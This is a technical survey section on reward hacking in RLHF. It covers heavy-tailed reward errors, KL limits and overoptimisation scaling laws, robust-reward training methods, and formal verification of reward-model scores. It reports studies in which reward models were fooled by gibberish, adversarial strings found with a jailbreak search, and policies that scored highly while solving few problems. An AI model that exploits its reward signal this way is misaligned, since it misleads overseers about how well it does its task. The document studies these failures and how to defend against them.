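Clipping the reward can discard information that matters, as Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and the designers care about the rare large gains and losses. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other. It loses 9.01 a day on average, but if the daily reward is clipped to between −1 and 1, it appears to earn 0.98 a day. The true reward is still heavy-tailed, and the error is now the part that clipping removed. Clipping can be harmless when the reward is only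 a stand-in for what the designers want. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for instance, clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1.

Even when clipping causes no distortion, the resulting bound may be weak. If measured and true reward both lie between 0 and 1 and nothing else is known, the error has a range of 2, and the bound allows the gap to grow by up to $\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. This limit reaches 1, the largest possible gap, at $K = 0.5$, and best-of-4 sampling exceeds that divergence.

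### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

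Random samples give little information about extreme scores, so the experiments also included a search for high-scoring strings, using a method designed to break the safety training of chat models. The best string scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. Selecting high-scoring texts raises the average far more at the same KL divergence.

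This is decent evidence that these two models had no catastrophic exploits, but it doesn't prove it. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, and Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual, but possible, for a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward to cancel out in the score.

According to the forum post, tails are likely to be heavier in open-ended tasks. Agents in physics simulators have found bugs that produce values thousands of times larger than normal, and a judge that grades on an unbounded scale could be manipulated into giving an enormous score.

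### Light tails are not enough

For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove an encouraging result. If the error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. The reason is short. The weight $\exp(\hat R/\beta)$ is the product of $\exp(R/\beta)$ and $\exp(e/\beta)$, and under independence the second factor has no effect on how true reward is distributed. The policy improves as if the scorer made no errors. (The tails have to be thin enough for an optimum to exist at every $\beta$, which rules out the exponential tail above.)

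Experiments contradict this picture. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true reward as KL increases. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the truth. Its preferences trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers then optimised a language model against these. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true reward gained was close to

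$$d(\alpha-\beta_1 d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d(\alpha'-\beta_2\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where the constants depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta_1)$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10.

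Independent normal errors can't produce the fall in true reward. Kwa and colleagues think it most likely happens because errors and true reward are dependent, so that the outputs with the most inflated scores tend to be bad. They also acknowledge that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavy tails.

If a scorer's error depends on the true reward, optimising the score can stop improving the true reward, even when the scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs within 1 of the mean get a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other outputs are scored correctly. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so the true reward of the selected outputs levels off. Its limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better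 outputs in the noisy group need a smaller error to reach a high score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the independence assumption and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. Dependence does change the outcome in the example above, even though both are light-tailed, so their result presumably relies on further conditions or a different way of classifying outcomes. They too construct a case in which over-optimisation occurs with a heavy-tailed error.

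The floor from the square-root limit still holds under dependence, but it may not help. In the noisy middle group, for example, the error has about the same tail as the score, so the allowance for error cancels the entire gain. The best-of-$n$ curve points to a similar problem. Gao and colleagues found that measured reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$. The gap between measured and true reward then contains a term in $d^2$, which is the KL divergence, and sub-Gaussian errors cannot sustain a gap that grows this fast. Either the curve stops holding at larger distances or the errors have a heavier tail, like the sub-gamma ones in Mroueh's second bound.

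### What the measurements say about setting a KL limit

Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty and found that, at a given KL divergence, it raised the measured reward with no detectable improvement in the true reward, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. They warn that this could depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same point on the curve, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

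Their experiments left open how the limit should depend on the amount of preference data. More data helped, but they found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses are the only information about them. No policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can then gain more true reward than

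$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term is the square-root limit again. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared.

The formula suggests letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons justifies raising the limit by about 0.69 nats, which for best-of-$n$ means roughly doubling $n$. Improvement is slow. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data term only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

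Aouad and colleagues tested the data term by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and training smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. They used 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, against 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close for the test to distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the larger models with noise-free labels, the results favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

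The new formula gives an upper bound on improvement but no lower bound. The proof also uses an ideal scorer, which rates each response at its expected true reward given the data. This scorer has no average reward gap under any policy, so the theory explains why true reward stops rising but not why it falls. The experiments covered best-of-$n$ and exponential reweighting of sampled responses, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

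## Sets of possible rewards: angles, parameters and distances

KL limits and density-ratio caps restrict the policy. Researchers have also worked from the other side, by describing a set $\mathcal U$ of rewards that might be the true one and looking for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal U}\;J_R(\pi),$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward if $R$ is the true reward. If the set does contain the true reward, the inner minimum is a floor under true performance. A larger set is more likely to contain it, but gives a lower floor.

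### Stopping before the true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* defines its set of possible rewards by an angle. As in the picture of hackable scores, each reward is an arrow in the space of occupancy measures $\mu$. The paper assumes that the true reward's arrow lies within an angle $\theta$ of the score's arrow $\hat R$, once we remove the parts of both that are the same for every policy.

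Suppose a training step changes the policy from $A$ to $B$, in a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to the score's arrow. The score then rises by $\|\hat R\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance. The true reward's arrow may lean a further $\theta$ away, and the true reward falls if $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. The step is therefore safe for every reward in the set exactly when

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_B)-\hat J(\pi_A)}{\|\mu_B-\mu_A\|}\;\ge\;\|\hat R\|\sin\theta.$$

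The stopping rule is to check this condition before each step and stop at the first step that fails it. Early steps usually pass, because a policy that still gives every action some probability can move straight along the arrow. Later, some probability reaches 0 or 1, and training then has to move along the boundary of the polytope, where the score rises more slowly.

Suppose a chatbot gets equal numbers of factual and open-ended questions. The score gives 3 points for citing a source on a factual question and 1 point for a long answer to an open-ended one. If the chatbot starts by doing each half the time, steepest ascent raises the citation rate three times as fast as the rate of long answers. The citation rate reaches 100% when the rate of long answers is 67%. After that, only the rate of long answers can increase, and the slope drops to 32% of its initial value. Since $\sin 18.4°$ is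 0.32, training may continue if $\theta$ is at most 18.4 degrees and must stop if it is larger.

Suppose long answers are really worth −0.5, which puts the true reward 28 degrees from the score. For one question of each kind, the true reward rises from 1.25 to 2.67 by the stopping point, and further training would lower it to 2.50. If the score had been correct, stopping there would have given a reward of 3.67 instead of 4.

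If the slope only decreases during training, as it does under steepest ascent, no other point on the path has a better worst case. If the slope sometimes increases, the rule still prevents a fall but may stop too early.

One can also optimise the worst case over all policies, not just those on one training path. A policy's occupancy measure can be split into a part of length $a$ along the score's direction and a part of length $b$ at right angles to it. Among possible true rewards of the same magnitude as the score, the worst gives the policy $\|\hat R\|(a\cos\theta-b\sin\theta)$. Every local maximum of this expression over occupancy measures is also a global maximum.

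The paper also bounds the regret, or shortfall from the best policy. If both arrows have length 1, it is at most

$$\text{diameter}-\|\mu_{\text{stop}}-\mu_{\text{start}}\|\cos\theta,$$

where the diameter is the largest distance between any two occupancy measures and $\theta$ is the actual angle. This is loose. In the chatbot example it allows a shortfall of 2.88, while the actual shortfall is 0.33. Even the untrained chatbot fell short by only 1.75.

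The researchers tested the stopping rule on 30,400 simulated cases, in environments such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They generated both rewards themselves, so they could compute the angle. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and the stopping rule prevented this every time. But using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

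The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues assume is also an angle. If each output counts in proportion to its probability under the reference policy, the correlation $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the distance the policy has moved. The same split then shows that the true reward rises by at least

$$r\,a-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2-a^2)}$$

standard deviations, where $a$ is the rise in measured reward in its own standard deviations. For the limited push against Wahi's scorer A, this puts the floor at 0.575, slightly better than the 0.556 from their theorem. The weighting matters in practice too. People can estimate a correlation by checking outputs from the reference policy, but the unweighted angle counts every state and action equally, including those that no sensible policy would visit.

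### How fragile is each training signal?

Language models have too many states to compute the stopping rule exactly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the set of possible rewards through the reward model's parameters.

SignCert-PO modifies a common training algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them all. An answer's advantage $A_j$ is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an error in the reward model flips an advantage's sign from negative to positive, training reinforces an answer it should suppress.

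The last layer of a reward model typically computes the score by multiplying a list of features $h$ by a list of weights $w$ and adding a constant. The allowed set contains every list of weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the trained one. Since the advantage is $w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average features, changing the weights by a distance $t$ changes it by at most $t\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

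$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|},$$

and the worst advantage in the set is $(1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j)\,A_j$. SignCert-PO trains on this worst value.

Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If the first answer's features are at distance 1 from the group average, its $\Delta$ is 0.5 and its training signal is multiplied by 0.8. If the second's are at distance 10, its $\Delta$ is 0.05 and its signal is multiplied by −1, so training suppresses it as strongly as it would otherwise have reinforced it. Ono and colleagues deliberately keep such negative multipliers. As a result, training also reinforces a below-average answer if the sign of its advantage is fragile enough, which does not seem cautious.

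The certificate covers the sign of one answer's advantage in one update. It does not give a lower bound on the trained policy's true reward, or show that the sign is correct. If the features do not distinguish a correct answer from a merely confident one, the sign can be wrong even when $\Delta_j$ is large. Ono and colleagues also point out that errors in the size of a score matter, because one badly overrated answer raises the group average and can flip the signs of the other answers' advantages.

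Robust optimisation usually looks for a single set of weights that is worst for all answers at once. The paper shows that this adds the same correction to every answer's update, whether or not the answer's score is reliable. Its method instead picks different worst-case weights for each answer. This separates reliable answers from fragile ones, but it guards against a combination of errors that no single reward model could make.

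In experiments on policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, a stronger model substituted for the true reward by comparing the policies' answers with human-written ones. On a summarisation task, the smallest policy won 15.7% of comparisons before training, 21.0% after ordinary training and 60.0% after training with SignCert-PO. On a test of general instructions, ordinary training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%. SignCert-PO came first in five of six settings. When the KL penalty was very small, however, the true reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

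There is also some evidence that the last layer is a reasonable stand-in for the whole model. When the researchers perturbed all the reward model's parameters, answers with a larger $\Delta_j$ kept their sign more often (rank correlation 0.72).

### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Suppose a model can give one of two answers, with scores of 1 and 0, and the scores may be wrong by 2 points in total. The policy that maximises the worst-case true reward then gives each answer half the time, and the scores have no influence on it. This is because whichever answer the model gives more often could really be worth 2 points less than its score.

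Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose minimising the worst-case regret instead, measured against the best policy under the same true reward. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, $\hat r_i$ its score and $\delta$ the total error allowed. The two worst cases are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{worst value}&=\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,\\ \text{worst regret}&=\max_i\bigl\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\bigr\}-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.\end{aligned}$$

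The second formula comes from supposing that answer $i$ is really worth $\delta$ more than its score. A policy that always gives this answer gains $\delta$, while the chosen policy gains only $\delta\pi_i$. In the example, with $\delta=2$:

| Share of the higher-scoring answer | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The coin flip has the best worst value of the three but also the worst regret. If the higher-scoring answer is really worth 3, the coin flip earns only 1.5. Minimising regret still favours the higher-scoring answer, giving it a 75% share. Minimising regret is less conservative than maximising the worst value because a reward that is bad for every policy causes little regret, so there is no reason to hedge against it.

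With more answers, every answer except the top one gets probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and the top answer gets the rest. Raising $\delta$ lowers the threshold, so more answers receive some probability. In the limit, all answers become equally likely, and a language model would produce random text. Extreme caution under a KL penalty instead leads back to a trusted policy.

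"Wasserstein" refers to a more general version in which the true reward varies between users. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of rewards is roughly the smallest average change that turns one into the other. Because expected reward depends only on each answer's average reward across users, the set reduces to average rewards whose errors total at most $\delta$.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks all answers in the same order as the score, minimising worst regret earns at least as much true reward as maximising worst value with the same $\delta$. This is weaker support than it seems, because if the ranking is right, always giving the top answer is best and neither method is needed. Within the allowed error, the true rewards in the example could also be 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, in which case the 75% policy earns 0.25 and the coin flip earns 0.5.

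Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so the training algorithm approximates the solution. It samples a group of answers and adds a bonus to each answer's score. The bonus is largest for answers with a high score and a low probability within the group. The exact formulas assume the model can choose its probabilities separately for each prompt, but real models share weights across prompts, so the worst-case regret computed from the formulas isn't a guarantee for the trained model.

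In the main experiment, a half-billion-parameter model trained against a reward model that agreed on 85.7% of pairs with a held-out reward model, which served as the true reward. The true reward peaked at 1.43 above its starting value with the regret method, 1.27 with the same algorithm without the bonus, and 0.79 with the worst-value method. A developer could find these peaks only by tracking the true reward. When the two reward models agreed on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed similarly.

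### One formula for ensembles

A reward model that outputs a single number does not show how uncertain it is. Some developers therefore train several and combine their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula.

Let $p$ be the believed distribution of an answer's reward, for instance the scores from the ensemble with equal weights. The worst case may use any other distribution $Q$, at a price of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from $p$. This gives an adjusted reward of

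$$\tilde r=\min_Q\bigl\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\bigr\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

which replaces the score during training. It is the KL dual again, with the sign reversed and the price fixed. If the right distribution is within a KL divergence of $K$ from $p$, the answer's expected reward is at least $\tilde r-\beta K$.

$\tilde r$ is the average score when $\beta$ is very large and becomes the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula is exactly the variance rule, $m-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

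Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and the other two give it 0:

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

At small $\beta$, the variance rule gives a value below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can justify such a value. They still recommend the variance rule as the default, because ensembles usually have only three to ten members, too few to estimate anything finer. With five members, even the variance has a typical error of 71%. But if $\beta$ is the training penalty, as they suggest, the 0.05 used in current recipes is small enough for the rule to go wrong in this example.

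The exact formula also misses errors that all members share. If all ten models overrate long answers by the same amount, it makes no correction, because a distribution that includes a reward no member gives has infinite KL divergence from $p$ and so can't be the worst case. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work that found this problem in real ensembles, which still rewarded irrelevant features when every member did.

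Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking, but the derivation doesn't require pessimism. They also give a Bayesian argument that leads to $+\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward of uncertain answers.

They report no experiments of their own, but take the practical success of the variance rule as a sign that real ensembles are fairly symmetric. The rule's results are mixed. In the summarisation test by Ono and colleagues, it cut the smallest policy's win rate to 6.1%, from 21.0% with ordinary training, although it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on general instructions. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the peak true reward was 1.00 with the rule and 1.27 without an ensemble. Both groups tested the rule as a competitor to their own method, and Ono and colleagues used smaller reward models in the ensemble to keep the total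 size comparable.

### Choosing the size of the set

Somebody has to choose the size of each of the four sets ($\theta$, $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ or $\beta$). Unless that size comes from a measurement of the scorer's errors, there is little reason to believe that the set contains the true reward.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* suggests estimating $\theta$ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward. Overestimating $\theta$ only loses reward, but underestimating it can let the true reward fall as far as it would have without the rule.

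Ono and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ so that a fixed share of answers in each batch falls below it. In one test the share was 40%, so training reversed the signals of the most fragile 40% of answers, however good the reward model was. They chose the method's settings by looking for the highest win rate according to the model that stood in for the true reward. The method needs no extra reward models while it runs, but tuning it this way requires a better judge.

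Wang and colleagues propose a pilot that compares the reward model with a stronger one on a small sample. They also propose a $\delta$ that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which they justify by applying the KL dual to the absolute error. For a fixed multiplier on the KL divergence, the resulting upper bound rises linearly with the divergence. They treat the bound's other term, which depends on the unknown errors under the reference policy, as a constant. In the reported runs, $\delta$ was 10 times the KL divergence, a factor chosen by searching over several values.

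Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the KL penalty in training, which removes a parameter. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two numbers play different roles. The KL penalty reflects how far developers are willing to let the policy move, and it would be a coincidence if it also described how wrong the reward model is. Hahami and colleagues add that the ensemble's variance has to match its real uncertainty, and recommend training reward models on graded preferences instead of yes-or-no labels to improve the match.

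Of these proposals, only the estimate of $\theta$ from expert judgements and the pilot for $\delta$ measure the scorer's error. The pilot covers only outputs of the starting policy, and its stronger reward model can also be wrong. Searching for settings that perform well is a sensible way to train a model, but good performance doesn't show that the true reward was in the set.

Developers can avoid choosing a size for the set of possible rewards by computing a threshold, the largest size at which a conclusion still holds. In the chatbot example, full training is safe if the true reward is within 18.4 degrees of the score. In the two-answer example, always giving the higher-scoring answer has no regret if the scores are wrong by at most 1 point in total. $\Delta_j$, before anyone chooses $\varepsilon$, is also a threshold of this kind. People can then check outputs separately to investigate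 whether the scorer's real error is below the threshold.

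## Bounding a reward network's score over a set of inputs

Learned scorers can greatly overrate worthless outputs. Zhang, Huo and colleagues found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) that the reward model ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2 gave nonsense text mean scores of up to 43.78, compared with 17.48 for reference answers. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained policies on process reward models, which score each step of a solution, in *Reward Under Attack* (2026). The policies received scores above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4% of the problems.

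A reward model's network is fixed after training, so anyone who has its weights can try to compute an upper bound on its score over a set of inputs. If the bound for a set of worthless answers is below the score of a good answer, neither an optimiser nor an outsider can find an answer in that set that scores higher than the good one. Researchers developed the methods for computing such bounds mainly for image classifiers and control systems.

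### From intervals to a linear program

Take a small network that reads two numbers, each between −1 and 1, and computes the score

$$s=\max(x_1+x_2,\,0)+\max(x_1-x_2,\,0).$$

Each maximum is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero.

Interval arithmetic computes the range of possible values through the network one operation at a time. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the score is at most 4. No input reaches 4, because both units would have to output 2, which requires $x_1 = 2$. The method is a relaxation because it doesn't account for the units sharing the same inputs, and so maximises over every pair of unit outputs between 0 and 2, including pairs that no input can produce.

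A tighter relaxation keeps some of the connection between a unit's input $z$ and its output $a$. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe an exact encoding with a variable $\delta$ that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the constraints are

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le u\,\delta,\qquad a\le z-l(1-\delta).$$

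Letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the maximisation into a linear program. Eliminating $\delta$ then leaves the upper limit $a\le u(z-l)/(u-l)$, a straight line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. In the example this line is $z/2+1$, so

$$s\;\le\;\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

This calculation is a solution to the linear program's dual. It assigns a multiplier of 1 to each unit's upper limit and to the constraint $x_1\le1$, and adding the three inequalities verifies the ceiling. No other multipliers give a lower ceiling, because the relaxed problem contains a point with a score of 3, where $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and both units are at 1.5. In the real network, both units would output 1 at that input.

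If a later layer subtracts a unit's output, the upper bound on the score needs a lower bound on that output instead, and $a\ge\alpha z$ is valid for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When bounding the example's score from below, $\alpha=1$ for both units gives $2x_1\ge-2$, while $\alpha=0$ gives the exact minimum of 0. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the contest described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, uses gradient ascent to find slopes that improve its bounds. The bound is still valid if this search stops early, just as any multiplier gives a valid upper bound in the KL dual.

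### Splitting the problem

Suppose we want to prove that the score never exceeds 2.5. The linear relaxation only shows that it never exceeds 3. Branch and bound divides the set of inputs into pieces, computes an upper bound on the score for each piece, discards the pieces whose bound is 2.5 or less, and divides the rest again.

We split on whether the first unit is on or off. When it is off, the score is at most $(x_1-x_2)/2+1\le2$, so we can discard that piece. When it is on, the upper bound is still 3, so we split on the second unit as well. The score is then $2x_1\le2$ with both units on and $x_1+x_2\le2$ with only the first on. The upper bound is now 2 on every piece, and the input (1, 0) reaches it, so 2 is the exact maximum.

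We can also split the range of an input. If we cut the range of $x_2$ into slices of width $w$, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of $2+w$. Four slices are enough to prove a bound of 2.5, but proving 2.01 takes 200, and the numbers of slices multiply when we split many inputs. Bunel and colleagues report that methods that split inputs do well on small problems but require a lot of computation or become ineffective on larger ones, and they developed a rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

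*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a method as sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and complete if it also always reaches the right answer. Interval arithmetic and the linear relaxation are sound but not complete. Branch and bound can be both, but it takes exponential time in the worst case. No known complete method avoids this, because ReLUs turn what would otherwise be an ordinary linear program into an NP-hard problem. A network with 100 units that could each be on or off has up to $2^{100}$ combinations to consider, though good bounds often let the search discard most of them.

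Splitting can also bound the probability that a property holds. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, add up the probabilities of the pieces where the property certainly holds to get a lower bound, and subtract those of the pieces where it certainly fails from one to get an upper bound. On aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs, their method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. If a reward model were small enough, the method could give an upper bound on the probability that the reference policy produces a flawed but high-scoring output. A quantilizer multiplies that probability by at most $1/q$, so the bound divided by $q$ would limit how often the quantilizer produces such an output. However, the problem is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP,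 and the method requires the probability of each piece of the input space, which is difficult to compute for text from a language model.

### How steeply the score can rise

A Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound with less computation. It is a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Ld$. The operator norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any vector, and ReLUs never increase the distance between two points. For a network of plain ReLU layers, the product of the layers' operator norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray explain in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025).

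In the example, each of the two layers stretches vectors by at most $\sqrt2$, so $L$ is at most 2. The score is 0 at the centre of the box and the corners are $\sqrt2$ away, so the score is at most 2.83 anywhere in the box. This bound is tighter here than the one from the linear relaxation. In deeper networks, the product of the layers' norms is often a very loose bound on $L$, because it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Ten layers with a norm of 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if no input is stretched that much.

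Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, combine a Lipschitz constant with testing. They consider edits that turn a correct solution into a wrong one, and define the loss as the amount by which such an edit raises the score. Suppose auditors test a finite set of edits and find a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on each. If every possible edit is within a distance $r$ of a tested one, then

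$$\text{worst loss}\;\le\;\varepsilon+L\,r,$$

because the nearest tested edit has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, and moving from it to the untested edit adds at most $Lr$.

A search can cover most of the possible kinds of edit and still leave a large worst-case loss. In a simulation with 576 cells, each standing for a kind of edit, Shihab and Afrin removed nearly all the loss in the cells that a search had visited. When the search had covered 96% of the cells, the worst remaining loss was 62% of the original maximum, and at 99.8% coverage it was 15%.

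Shihab and Afrin also put numbers from a real process reward model into the formula, using a grid of five types of edit at five strengths. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $L=0.46$, the ceiling stayed at 0.48 until the tests covered all 25 cells, and then fell to 0.02. They say that neither figure is certified. They used an observed ratio for $L$, so the true constant could be larger. The 0.02 figure also depends on treating all edits in a cell as identical, although two texts in the same cell can differ greatly.

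To avoid that problem, the distance would have to describe texts in much more detail, and the number of tests would then explode. Suppose $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 describe each edit, and auditors test five evenly spaced values of each number in every combination. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $L$:

| Numbers describing an edit | Tests | Largest distance to a test | Ceiling on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
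| 2 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 768 | about $10^{537}$ | 2.77 | 1.29 |

The language model BERT, which is small by current standards, uses 768 numbers in its internal layers. With that many, the ceiling exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so it rules nothing out. Each test covers so little of the box's volume that any ceiling below 1 needs at least $10^{384}$ tests, however they are arranged.

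### Scale and tightness

Eleven teams entered the 2026 verification competition, up from eight in the contest that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers ran the tools on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The number of parameters matters, but so does the number of inputs that can vary:

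| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Varying inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

The reward model that overrated nonsense text has 8 billion parameters, 58 times as many as the largest network in the competition and about 100,000 times as many as the image transformers, whose design is closer to a language model's. A network can also be on the list without the tools having solved every problem for it, and the large image classifier had only 18 problems.

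Researchers have computed guarantees for parts of language models. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects the mistakes of text classifiers by adjusting the weights of one layer near the end, then computes a radius within which changes to that layer's input cannot alter the predicted label. The radius is the winning label's lead over the runner-up divided by $2L$, where $L$ bounds only the last part of the network. In random tests, labels first changed at about 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and at 250 to 400 times for BERT itself.

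Hsu and colleagues conclude from random tests that the repaired classifiers are much more robust than the certificate shows. They may well be right, but random tests are weak evidence for this. In 768 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/28 of its length in any given direction, so random tests can miss a small change in the most harmful direction. The true slack could be much smaller than 25 or 400. A search directed at finding harmful changes would give a better estimate.

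Lipschitz bounds can be much tighter if training keeps the constant small. Tobler and colleagues trained a classifier with eight hidden layers this way to recognise handwritten digits. Their certifier proved that small changes could not alter the classification of 95.74% of 10,000 test images. Directed attacks showed that the true figure was at most 1.72 percentage points higher. The approach worked less well on colour photographs of objects. The classifier was right 57.7% of the time and both right and certified 36% of the time, even though the allowed changes were smaller.

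### Certifiers that certify too much

Tobler and colleagues built their certifier after finding that a published one could declare unsafe outputs safe. The published program computed Lipschitz constants for a classifier and used them to check each output. In one test, the researchers rescaled the weights of two layers in opposite directions, which left the classifier's behaviour essentially unchanged. Because of a bug, the program then computed constants that were far too small and reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and safe from changes of size up to 1.58. For 8,682 of those images, the researchers found a change within that limit that altered the classification.

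A second bug certified any output in which all classes had equal scores. In a third failure, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero when the weights were very small.

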